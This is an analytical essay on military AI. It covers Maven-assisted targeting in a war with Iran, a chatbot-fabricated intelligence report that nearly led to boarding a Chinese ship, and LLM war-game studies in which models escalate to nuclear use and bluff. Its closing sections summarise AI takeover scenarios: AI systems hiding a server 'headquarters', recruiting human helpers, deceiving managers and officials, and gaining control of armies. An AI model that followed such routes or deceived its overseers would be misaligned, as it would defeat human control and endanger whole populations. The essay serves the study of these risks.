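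A reviewer with twenty seconds can catch an obvious mistake, such as a woman's voice on a telephone that supposedly belongs to a male fighter, but doesn't have time to investigate why the software gave a man a high score. He may have scored high because he had bought a militant's old telephone.

### Maven and the war with Iran

Palantir's Maven Smart System puts satellite images, drone video and other intelligence on one map, marks possible targets and helps military staff match them with weapons. Katrina Manson reported in Bloomberg in February 2024 that soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 per cent of the time and could fall below 30 per cent in snow. One targeting officer estimated that they could sign off 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it, which works out at 45 seconds per target instead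 of two minutes.

Image recognition has improved since then, but the Pentagon has published no error rate for the war with Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, with Maven's help, and 13,000 in the first month. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but many officers worked in parallel and may have prepared targets beforehand, so this rate doesn't show how long anyone spent on each. Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, told O'Connor that the time for review was "exceedingly small" and that mistakes would follow.

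On the first day, 28 February 2026, a strike hit a girls' elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. O'Connor gives the toll as 156 civilians, including 120 children. According to Chennamkulath's *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026), the site had changed, but nobody had adequately updated the military's record of it. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). This was his opinion, and the Pentagon has not released its own inquiry, so how much AI contributed is still uncertain.

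Outdated records can mislead people without any AI. In May 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because the databases that should have flagged it still had its former address. AI lets an army act on more outdated records in a day. Larry Lewis, who used to advise the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths in such strikes often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI that merely copies existing practice can speed up these errors. Lewis cares less about whether a person or a machine decides than about whether anyone checks the results afterwards. In his experience, armies rarely ask for tools that would help prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them.

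US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, has since tightened its procedures and now uses more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Palantir also changed Maven so that it re-examines the intelligence before recommending a target, according to Keating's *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* (2026). These changes are sensible because a program can compare the dates of 1,000 files without a person's lapses in attention. But they also give officers another reason to assume that someone, or some program, has already checked the intelligence.

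### Software on the drone and language models at headquarters

The program that steers a drone onto a truck is a very different kind of AI from the chatbot that writes a summary for an intelligence officer. The drone's program is small, runs on a cheap onboard computer and does one job. It takes in video and puts out the position of an object, perhaps with a label such as "truck". It has no way to represent a goal such as taking over a ministry. A general-purpose language model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT, runs on large servers, works with text, images and code, and can attempt almost any office task.

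Drone recognition programs and language models also fail in different ways. When a drone's recognition program mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, the result is visible at once. A language model can include an invented fact in a fluent paragraph, which people then copy into other documents. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, objects to using language models for targeting at all and says their outputs are often only 50 per cent accurate. She does not tie the figure to a military task or a particular model, and accuracy varies enormously with both, so it does not show how often the models failed in Iran.

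US Central Command used Claude while its maker, Anthropic, was in a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes the chatbot as one part of a much larger system. Manila Bulletin's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026) reports testimony to Congress by Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who leads the Air Force's special operations. He said his troops had used AI "bots" to turn top-secret intelligence into a version with a lower classification within seconds, so that drone operators could have it. A mistake in this seemingly clerical work could expose a source or drop the sentence that said the target was doubtful.

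The programs that release or steer weapons today are mostly too narrow to plan anything, and the models that can plan are mostly used in offices, where a person decides whether their output leads to the use of a weapon. An AI takeover through the army would require one system to both plan and control weapons, as in the hypothetical swarm with an AI system at its headquarters. This would happen if a language model were given the authority to task drones directly. It would also happen if staff always approved what the model proposed, even though no official would have decided to hand over control.

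### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military about a Chinese ship in the Middle East. It stated that the ship was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. This was false, and it came from a chatbot. The public learned of it on 18 September from Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, an article for CNN. Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* (2026) relays the sequence:

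1. US Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, had intelligence about the ship's manifest, the list of what it carried.
2. An analyst asked a chatbot to assess it. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo.
3. The analyst used AI a second time to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, which went out to military officials.
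4. The military prepared to intercept the ship. Armed personnel got ready to board it, and aircraft took off.
5. Shortly before the operation was due to start, officials looked into the report more closely and discovered the chatbot's part in it.

People caught the error, but late. CNN credits unnamed "officials," while The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* mistakenly credits an analyst. The officials' reasons for suspicion are not public.

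The rest of the account also comes from unnamed sources. Four told CNN that the military had moved to intercept the ship, two said that a boarding party was preparing, and two said that aircraft were in the air. One source called the report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war". CNN could not find out what the cargo was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The Pentagon did not comment. Four sources are decent evidence that the operation was close, but the claim that it almost started a war is one person's judgement.

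One precedent makes war look less likely. In 1993 the United States accused another Chinese ship, the Yinhe, of taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American warships shadowed it for weeks, and inspectors then searched it in a Saudi port and found nothing. China was furious, but nobody fired a shot. The case shows only that a false accusation can end peacefully, because armed Americans boarding a ship by surprise in the middle of a war would have been more dangerous than an agreed inspection in port. It also shows that intelligence services could be wrong about a Chinese ship's cargo long before they used chatbots.

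A source told CNN that similar fabrications had turned up elsewhere in the intelligence community since such systems began to spread. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's January 2026 strategy aims to give three million civilian and military personnel access to leading AI models. Officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different tools under different safety standards.

### Automation bias, and trust in a familiar form

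Keating calls the ship incident a textbook case of automation bias, which fits, since the analyst seems to have accepted the chatbot's answer without checking it against the manifest. Research on ordinary users makes this plausible. In January, researchers at the Wharton business school found that people using language models spend less and less time scrutinising the results and follow the model's judgement even when they know it is wrong, which the researchers call "cognitive surrender" (Defense One, 2026). A Princeton paper from February found that chatbots' flattery gives users false confidence in what they already believe.

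It does not fit the people who received the report, who apparently didn't know that a machine was involved. The report came in the standard format from a command they knew, and they trusted it as they would any other. The analyst's second use of AI may have done more damage than the first, because people are more likely to doubt a chatbot's answer on a screen than the same answer in an official report, which carries the authority of the whole organisation.

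Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs crisis simulations at Stanford University's Hoover Institution and used to be an Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that there had always been bad intelligence officers who didn't ask where their data came from. She said AI makes it much easier to be confident and much harder to see where the data came from. Better training might help the analyst, but the recipients needed a link to the manifest and a label showing that a chatbot had identified the cargo.

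### Does a human in the loop help?

Keating uses the incident to argue that military AI remains dangerous even with a human in the loop, because of automation bias. He suggests that although aligning AI deserves the attention it gets, the bigger risk may come from how the people who work with it behave.

The evidence supports the claim that a human in the loop is not enough. A person approved the Patriot launches in 2003, Israeli officers approved Lavender's targets, and somebody probably approved the strike on Minab. The ship's case also shows that human review can help, because a review stopped the operation. Keating writes that it is unclear how the error came to light. The details are missing, but CNN says that officials re-examined the analyst's report.

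Officials caught this error, unlike the one in Minab, partly because a cargo ship is slow, which gave them time. They could also check the material behind the report instead of judging its summary. And boarding a Chinese ship is so serious that somebody was likely to ask for the evidence, which nobody does for each of 1,000 targets on the first day of a war. The officer who reviewed the school may have had seconds, and may have seen only the outdated record behind the recommendation, which could hardly reveal the error.

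A human in the loop therefore helps to the extent that the person has time, independent information and permission to stop the attack. This safeguard is weaker than politicians suggest in their speeches, though stronger than Keating's title suggests. It works worst when making many decisions quickly, which is what armies most want AI for. "Human on the loop" supervision is weaker still, and Americans for Responsible Innovation expects it to collapse under real conditions.

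Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions*, a commentary from West Point, concludes that control depends mainly on how a system is designed, because a person watching in real time cannot reliably correct for a bad design. This is right about Minab, where a rule against using old records would have helped more than another reviewer. It is less convincing about the ship, where an analyst improvised by using a general-purpose chatbot to identify cargo. Designers can't build in safeguards for uses they don't know about, so armies that hand out such tools widely will still depend on somebody being suspicious.

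Keating's comparison with misalignment is harder to assess. The incidents show that human error with AI already kills people or nearly causes crises, but not that it is a bigger risk overall than misalignment, since a danger that has not yet materialised has no incidents to count.

### How many people could autonomous weapons kill?

The worst single error in these wars killed fewer people than the Vincennes did in 1988. In their chapter for an Open Book Publishers volume on global risk, Maas and colleagues asked whether autonomous weapons could cause a global catastrophe, which they defined as at least a million deaths across several regions of the world, within a period of minutes to several years. They concluded that such a catastrophe was unlikely in the near future.

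Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, had estimated that a small killer drone might cost $100. If half of the drones succeeded and delivery doubled the cost, killing 100,000 people would cost $40 million. Maas and colleagues compared this with the price of nuclear weapons, such as $48.5 million for an American Minuteman III missile with three warheads, and judged drones somewhat less cost-effective; a state that wanted to kill on this scale would usually have other means.

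The other obstacle was production. Maas and colleagues cited a 2019 forecast by Janes, a defence information company, that the world would buy about 2,000 attack drones and 80,000 surveillance drones over the next decade. Consumers were buying far more, about five million in 2020 and an expected 9.6 million in 2030, so a catastrophe might become possible if that whole industry switched to making weapons. Maas and colleagues acknowledged that a motivated state could raise production, but they still thought the small military market suggested how hard it would be to get enough drones in the next decade or so.

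This premise no longer holds. In July 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Ukraine was making 10 million drones a year and aiming for 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). In late November РБК-Україна's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів* (2026) put 2026 output of FPV drones alone at about 8 to 9 million. At that rate Ukraine makes 2,000 of them in a little over two hours. Janes was counting larger and more expensive aircraft, but FPV drones are relevant here because they carry explosives and kill people.

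These are Ukrainian claims, and Ukraine has reasons to appear productive, but purchasing data support the trend. *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) reports that the defence ministry's procurement agency ordered 5.5 times as many drones as in the same months of 2025 and received almost 3.7 times as many. The headline is wrong because 3.7 times as many is a rise of 270 per cent, and because the figure covers one agency's deliveries rather than national production. Even if the official totals were ten times too high, the forecast would be badly out of date.

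If half of 10 million drones each killed one person, as in Aguirre's calculation, Ukraine's output would kill five million people a year, but the actual toll is nowhere near that. Most of the drones need a pilot, many never arrive, and several may attack the same vehicle or trench. Soldiers also protect themselves with jammers, nets and cover. FPV drones typically fly tens of kilometres at most, so somebody must first bring them near their targets, and a convoy carrying a few million of them would be very easy to spot.

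Autonomy would remove some of these obstacles. Drones would no longer need pilots, and jamming the radio link would not stop them. Bondar's figures imply that autonomy could also raise the hit rate several times over. It would not improve range, battery life or transport. Civilians would be much easier to hit than soldiers, so losses at the front are a poor guide to what a massacre would look like. At $500 per drone, closer to the price of an FPV drone in Ukraine, Aguirre's method puts the cost of killing a million people at about $2 billion, which many governments could afford.

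The judgement of Maas and colleagues still seems right for a global catastrophe in the next few years, but for different reasons from theirs. There are now enough drones to cause one, but they would be difficult to deliver in several regions at once and would meet defences, and hardly any government wants to kill a million people this way. Terrorists are more often willing, but Maas and colleagues doubted that they could prepare an attack of that size undetected.

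Their definition also excludes the most worrying case, a government using drones against its own population. Such a government would control the territory, could move the weapons openly and would face few defences. If it killed a million people in one country, that would not count as a global catastrophe, because it would not span several regions. Maas and colleagues mention mass repression and genocide as cases that need more research. They see a considerably higher potential for global catastrophe in the interaction between AI and nuclear weapons, which already have the range and destructive power that cheap drones lack.

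## Language models in crisis simulations and nuclear command, 2023 to 2026

Unlike a drone's recognition software, a language model can advise people on whether to threaten a nuclear strike, and armed forces became interested in such advice early. In July 2023 Bloomberg reported that the US Department of Defense was testing five language models on a simulated conflict. Academics soon ran their own tests, mostly by having models play war games, which armies also use to study crises that are too rare or dangerous to observe.

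### The experiments of 2024

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had a language model govern each of eight fictional countries, named after colours and loosely based on real ones. Each game covered 14 simulated days. Every day, each country could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list that ranged from trade talks to a full nuclear attack. A separate model then described the consequences. The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and GPT-4-Base in 30 games each, ten starting in peace, ten with an invasion and ten with a cyberattack.

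The researchers scored every action by severity, giving −2 points to steps towards peace, 4 to posturing, 12 to non-violent escalation, 28 to violence and 60 to a nuclear attack. All five models escalated at the start, and none significantly de-escalated over the fortnight. They also kept building up their armies, although they could have disarmed and gained political stability in the game.

GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. In the games that began in peace, nuclear attacks made up 0.21 per cent of GPT-3.5's actions. The eight countries together took almost 600 actions per game, so this was an average of 1.2 nuclear attacks per game. For GPT-4-Base the share was 7 per cent, or about 20 attacks per game. GPT-4-Base was a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not trained to follow instructions or avoid harm, and it once justified an attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it."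 GPT-3.5's reasoning was more conventional. Playing the country Red, it attacked Purple to eliminate the nuclear weapons that Purple had just acquired.

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) argued that such results had caused too much alarm. They replayed the peaceful scenario with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. Instructing it to think about de-escalation before acting reduced its average score by 57 per cent, and making its output less random reduced it by 48 per cent. They concluded that calls to restrict language models in national security were premature. But the instruction was under 50 words long and required no expertise, so a careless or belligerent officer could probably increase a model's aggression just as easily.

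Unlike those two studies, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) had human players. The 214 participants had backgrounds in the armed forces, intelligence, government or academia, and played in 48 teams. Each team advised an American president during a crisis near Taiwan, where small Chinese militia boats faced a US aircraft carrier group. In the first move, the teams set rules for using a new AI weapon. In the second, the weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and the teams recommended a response. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game separately by simulating a team's discussion.

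There were 21 possible actions, none of them nuclear. GPT-3.5 matched the experts' frequency on 16 of them, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9, so the more capable models did not behave more like the experts. All three models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, so they were not more aggressive in every respect. GPT-3.5 fired at Chinese vessels more often when the researchers included the president's priorities in the briefing, which began with protecting American lives and ended with avoiding escalation.

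The simulated advisers also agreed with each other far too readily, and this "farcical harmony" persisted when the researchers told the models to make them argue. Describing every adviser as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath did not significantly change the decisions. If an army used one of these models to predict how a particular foreign leader would act, the prediction would mainly reflect the model's own tendencies.

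### Payne's nuclear crises

The models of 2024 are now several generations old. At King's College London, Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They played the leaders of two nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, in 21 games with a total of 329 turns. On each turn, both sides did the following at the same time:

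1. They assessed the crisis and their opponent.
2. They predicted the opponent's next move.
3. They announced what they intended to do.
4. They chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement.

The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The side that escalated further gained territory, and a side with a large enough lead won the game. Payne also built in accidents, giving a nuclear-level move a 5 to 15 per cent chance of becoming an action one to three steps more severe.

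By Payne's count, 95 per cent of the games included tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes on military targets rather than all-out war. This figure has since been widely misquoted. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a commentary in the online magazine AI Frontiers, says the models reached for the nuclear trigger "95% of the time". The figure is actually the share of games in which either side made at least one strike, and a game could last 40 turns. It may also be slightly too high, because Payne counted every action from "limited nuclear use" upwards, and that range includes two threats against cities that involve no explosion.

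All-out nuclear war occurred in three games. In two of them, GPT-5.2 had chosen a less severe action and an accident escalated it. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, in the third game. Claude often threatened cities but never attacked them.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when games had a deadline. In open-ended games it was restrained and lost all four of its matches against the other models. In games that ended on a fixed turn, it won six out of eight. On the last turn of a race for mineral rights, it was behind and used a nuclear weapon because "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". Payne suspects that OpenAI's training had made the model reluctant to escalate but had not ruled escalation out. The results fit that explanation, but the games with deadlines also had more desperate plots, and Payne concedes that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from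 that of the plots.

No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing. Payne finds this alarming, but I would expect it from the rules, because a concession gave up territory and territory decided the winner. The briefings also discouraged concessions. Gemini did roughly what its briefing recommended when it chose all-out war. The players in that scenario had read that whoever hesitated faced annihilation and that success required "decisive nuclear action".

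Payne also reports deception. At low levels of escalation, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time, but once nuclear weapons were involved it usually went further than it had announced. This matters for takeover risk because an AI system that wanted to seize power would have to hide its plans. However, the game let players announce one action and take another, so bluffing was a legitimate move. Claude's play is evidence that a model can mislead an opponent when its role calls for it, but it is little evidence of whether the model would mislead the people it works for.

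### Are newer models more willing to use nuclear weapons?

GPT-4 never used nuclear weapons in the 2024 game, while its successors used them in most of Payne's games. But the rules were different, and none of these studies tested old and new models in the same game.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the largest test of recent models, suggests much more restraint. The researchers come from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and Scale AI, a company that has worked on military decision systems. They wrote 151 scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and asked eight models every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, a model had to recommend one of five options: no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force.

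Every model recommended nuclear use in under 2 per cent of these answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common. Threats and use together made up between 8 per cent of the answers for ERNIE and 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models.

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, got almost the opposite result with a different question. The model advises Alpha, a country with nuclear weapons, in a conflict with a country that has none. A launch wins immediately and nobody can retaliate. Four of the nine models launched in at least 83 per cent of runs under every condition, even when Alpha was already certain to win.

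GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 studies, and its results show how much depends on the test:

- In Payne's games it reached the level that counts as tactical nuclear use in one of six open-ended games and in all eight with a deadline.
- In Touchent's scenarios it launched in 93 to 100 per cent of the runs.
- In Jensen and colleagues' benchmark it recommended nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its answers about escalation.

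The studies showed no difference between model generations as large as these differences within one model. Newer models reason at greater length and bluff more skilfully, but there is no good evidence that they are more or less warlike than older ones. Developers have since replaced the models in these studies, so the results apply to early 2026 at best.

### Wording, stakes and human players

Small changes in wording also affect whether a model launches. When Alpha was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of Touchent's runs in English and in none in Japanese. In Japanese it wrote about the "moral cost" of a strike, although the question did not mention morality. Touchent suspects that the Japanese texts in the training data reflect the memory of the atomic bombings, but outsiders cannot inspect that data. Adding an instruction to do all the reasoning in English raised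 the launch rate from 40 to 93 per cent.

Jensen and colleagues found that the models chose nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and in 10 per cent when advising the United States. This difference need not be bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines and a good adviser would take them into account. The models were also inconsistent when only the order of the options changed, which is harder to excuse. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. On 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

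None of the players in these simulations faced real consequences. Rivera and colleagues told their models that the decisions would have real consequences, but the simulated countries had names like Red and Purple, so the scenario looked a lot like a game. Touchent presented the decision as a board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. A launch in a board game is therefore weak evidence of what the same model would recommend in a real crisis. It is better evidence of what the model would recommend in military planning, where most questions are hypothetical and an officer might well describe them in game terms.

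People who play war games don't risk their lives either, so the fairest comparison is with people playing the same game. Payne's study had no human players. It compared the models with real leaders, who faced the threat of real retaliation and have not used nuclear weapons in war since 1945. The study therefore cannot establish that AI models are more willing than humans to start a nuclear war, although AI Frontiers describes a newspaper headline making that claim as accurate.

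Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, compared recent models with humans in simulations without nuclear weapons. Six models received the same briefings and options as students in American university courses who had played through crises over Taiwan, the Arctic, the Middle East and a wildfire. The models chose the same action as the students in 25 to 54 per cent of cases in the first round, but only 16 to 33 per cent in the second. Both the students and the models escalated between the rounds. But there seems to have been only about one student group per country or organisation, so nobody knows how often two groups of students would have agreed.

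The biggest difference between these games and reality is how much authority the model has. Rivera's and Payne's models acted as the government, with no general to object and no president to overrule them. A real model would more likely draft a list of options for a staff officer to pass on. That removes most of the danger of a sudden launch, but it makes the model's inconsistency harder to see. An officer who asks only once can't know whether a second attempt would have added a nuclear threat to the list or removed one.

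### Where AI could enter nuclear command and control

A decision to use nuclear weapons depends on several stages, and AI could enter at each of them:

1. **Early warning.** Satellites and radars look for missiles. AI could classify their signals faster, but it would have to learn from tests and simulations, because nobody has recorded a real nuclear attack by missile. It might fail on something unfamiliar, like the sunlight that fooled the satellites on Petrov's shift.
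2. **Intelligence fusion.** Analysts combine images, intercepted messages and reports to judge what an enemy is preparing. A language model could summarise them, and could invent a detail, as a chatbot did about the Chinese ship's cargo.
3. **Option planning.** Staff prepare possible responses for the leader to compare. A model could draft or rank them, which is the task that Jensen and colleagues' benchmark most resembles.
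4. **Communications.** Networks carry warnings up and orders down. AI could route messages around damaged links or detect intruders, but a fault could delay an order to stand down or make a commander believe that the capital was gone.
5. **Launch.** Somebody authorises the use of weapons and crews carry out the order. AI at this stage would decide on an attack or trigger it.

Governments' best-known promises are about the decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 President Joe Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed that people, not AI, should control it. Their agreement was a political statement rather than a treaty, and it included no way to check compliance. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, including the United States, China and Russia, have promised human control in some form. The other two are Israel and North Korea.

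The United States has gone further in its written commitments. Section 1638 of its defence authorisation act for 2025 calls for a human in the loop in nuclear decisions, according to AI Frontiers. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review had already promised a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decision. That promise covers warning and intelligence, but still allows AI to be used in them. General Anthony Cotton, then commander of American nuclear forces, said in October 2024 that AI would improve decision-making but must never make the decisions.

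In China, Xi Jinping has the authority to launch nuclear weapons as chairman of the Central Military Commission. AI Frontiers cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. This is somewhat reassuring, but a military is unlikely to advertise its most secret projects.

Russia's promise of human control is hard to interpret because the crew of Perimeter, the Soviet retaliation system, would have taken part in a launch but might not have been free to refuse it. Any promise of human control is ambiguous in the same way, because a government could technically keep it while software produced the warning, the intelligence and the list of options.

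### Would a government hand over the launch decision?

AI Frontiers argues that no government is likely to let AI decide whether to use nuclear weapons, now or later. An enemy could try to manipulate the data an AI system receives, and developers have found it very hard to make systems resistant to this. There is also no data from past nuclear wars to train on. Political leaders, especially dictators, trust their own judgement and would not give up the most important decision of their lives. According to the article, Biden and Xi could easily agree to keep this decision in human hands because neither would have considered giving it to AI.

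The commentary also argues that armies have little need for AI in nuclear war. They want AI to find moving targets and strike them repeatedly, as in the war with Iran, but most nuclear targets are large and chosen in advance.

These are good reasons to doubt that a president will ever let a chatbot launch missiles. But the political reason is weaker than it looks, because some Soviet leaders considered making Perimeter fully automatic. A leader who trusts himself may still want such a system if he fears dying before he can give the order.

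AI Frontiers thinks the real danger is that AI makes people readier for war, in three ways:

- **Arms racing.** China deters the United States with about 600 nuclear warheads against 3,700, but leaders may believe that second place in AI means total defeat. That gives them a reason to act before they fall behind.
- **Miscalculation.** Governments can count an enemy's missiles but not the quality of its AI. They may also believe fabricated images, or assume that AI favours whoever strikes first, much as European armies wrongly assumed about railways and artillery before 1914.
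- **Speed.** Hypersonic glide weapons manoeuvre around sensors, so defenders detect them late. AI Frontiers estimates that this could cut the time for a decision from 15 to 30 minutes to less than ten.

The point about speed weakens the claim that nobody will delegate. A leader with eight minutes has to rely on somebody else's assessment, and if only software can produce one in time, the leader will rely on software. AI Frontiers is right that politicians won't blindly follow a machine's advice against their own judgement. But advice usually shapes that judgement, and politicians may not know that a machine had any part in it, just as the officials who received the false report about the Chinese ship didn't know.

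The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), published a month before the commentary, starts from this problem and draws on workshops with more than 300 participants. It argues that the risk comes from the interaction between capable tools and the institutions that use them, so it can arise without any government formally handing over control. It treats risk as the product of threat, vulnerability and consequence, and argues that AI can increase all three at once by giving attackers new abilities, hiding errors inside systems that few people understand, and leaving less time to correct them.

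This framework doesn't show how likely an AI-assisted nuclear crisis is, but it fits the known incidents better than the idea that the danger begins when a machine receives launch authority. It also allows for a more extreme possibility that AI Frontiers leaves out. If AI systems become much more autonomous, weak oversight could let the systems themselves become the threat, as well as let human mistakes through.

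Despite their different tones, both publications warn about shrinking decision times and human error, but they recommend different measures. AI Frontiers dismisses "purely symbolic measures to keep AI from nuclear weapons" and would rather limit hypersonic weapons. The Federation of American Scientists wants stricter approval, independent review, audit logs and tests with human operators for "nuclear-adjacent systems", a category that would plausibly include warning and intelligence software. These rules would be more than symbolic, because an independent review of a government's warning software could delay a system that its generals want now. A promise never to let AI launch missiles changes nothing if the government had no such plans.

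## How AI would gain military power in the takeover scenarios, 2022 to 2026

A chatbot can set off a crisis by making a false claim about a ship's cargo, even though it has nothing to gain. An AI system trying to rule a country would need hard power, and it would start without soldiers or weapons. Anyone who thinks an AI takeover is possible therefore has to explain how the system would gain that power.

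Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, distinguishes three routes:

- AI turns an arsenal that people built. In most versions this means drones that the military has already put under AI control.
- AI has weapons of its own made, in automated factories or by people it has persuaded to help.
- AI gets armed forces not to resist. It might talk or threaten leaders into ordering their troops to stand down, or it might control something so dangerous, such as nuclear weapons, that nobody dares to fight.

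All three of Jake Steckler's routes to a takeover require a misaligned system and people who give it an opportunity. Steckler, who has commanded a US Army company with attack helicopters and drones, thinks a takeover is improbable because so much would have to go wrong. But his routes also fit the scenarios of people who disagree with him, and the best-known scenarios combine the routes.

### Weapons of its own

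In Bostrom's 2014 scenario, a superintelligent system invents its weapons. In 2022, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued that even AI systems with roughly human abilities could win if there were enough of them. He made the argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog, Cold Takes.

Karnofsky supposed that training the first such system would take 10³⁰ computing operations and that running one copy would take 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computing power used for training could then run copies for a total of 10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. That is enough for several hundred million copies to work for a year each, more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, reserves included. The copies could also earn money and rent more computers. Karnofsky took the rough figures for training and running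 the system from a report by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, and chose a low value for each. Her central estimates would give even more copies, though at a later date.

Hundreds of millions of office workers are still not an army. Karnofsky set aside the question of why they would turn on people and described how they might arm themselves if they did:

1. Companies and governments run AI systems throughout the economy. The systems mostly behave well, because isolated revolts would fail.
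2. Some of them acquire an "AI headquarters", a place where they can run servers without anyone switching them off.
3. From there they earn money, recruit human helpers, develop weapons and break into other people's computers.
4. Once they are strong enough to win, they attack, and AI systems elsewhere join in.

AI systems could set up the headquarters by bribing or threatening people into renting buildings and servers for them, so that on paper everything would belong to humans. They could instead take over a company's servers from within and show its managers false evidence of useful work.

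This route depends above all on the AI surviving the period between the second step and the fourth. While most of the servers are in a few places, people who understand what is happening can attack them or shut them down. In the forum discussion *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, one participant similarly argues that an AI system would be most exposed to attack while it was building robots, so it would have to build them fast and, at first, in secret. Doing both would be hard, because a fast-growing factory uses a lot of electricity and takes a lot of deliveries. Karnofsky thinks that a headquarters could pass for an ordinary business until it was strong, and that even then people might not be sure how dangerous it was.

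In his view, running only a few advanced systems would not be enough, because that would leave plenty of computing power for any system that escaped, made a few copies of itself and found human helpers. This scenario depends more on poor computer security than on armies.

An AI system might not need a secret factory to build robots, because it could take over ones that customers had already bought and installed. RAND, an American research organisation, warns that millions of robots in civilian use could be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI system. RAND expects robots to do more good than harm in most settings, but it is concerned about very capable AI combined with robots that move around easily, handle objects skilfully and carry powerful computers.

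### An arsenal that people hand over

In the best-known scenario of 2025, governments order the factories themselves. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors wrote *AI 2027* (2025) as a story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. They wanted to work out one concrete sequence of events. It was not their central forecast, since *AI 2027* gives their own median dates as 2028 to 2035. In the worse of the story's two endings, the following happens:

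1. In autumn 2027, researchers find signs that OpenBrain's best system, Agent-4, is misaligned. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using it, because DeepCent is only two months behind.
2. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that serves Agent-4's aims. Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to senior officials and military leaders.
3. In 2028 Agent-5 convinces the US military that China is using AI to build terrifying new weapons, and promises to match them within months. The generals overcome their discomfort and take humans out of the loop. In Beijing, the Chinese AI systems make the same argument about America.
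4. Both countries waive regulations in special zones where AI directs the building of factories. By the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month.
5. In 2029 the two sides agree to end the arms race and replace their AI systems with a joint one. It is supposed to serve both countries, but it serves the two AI systems that designed it.
6. In 2030 the joint system kills most people with biological weapons, and drones kill the survivors.

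Agent-5 does not have to push hard for the handover in the third step because, according to the short version of *AI 2027*, "it's what the humans wanted to do anyways". Agent-5's warning also comes true, as each country responds by building the weapons that the other feared. American forces got ready to board the Chinese ship because of a chatbot's mistake, so officers could plausibly act on a machine's claim about a rival. In the story, Agent-5 makes the claim deliberately, and nobody checks it in time.

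AI 2027 describes Agent-5 as extremely good at ordinary lobbying, without assuming that a superintelligent system could talk anyone into anything. It argues that the plot would work even if Agent-5 were only as persuasive as a typical corporate lobbyist. That seems to overestimate lobbyists, who persuade governments to buy weapons but don't get to command them. The difference between selling weapons and commanding them is smaller with AI, because an army that buys a system to direct its drones is also letting that system direct them.

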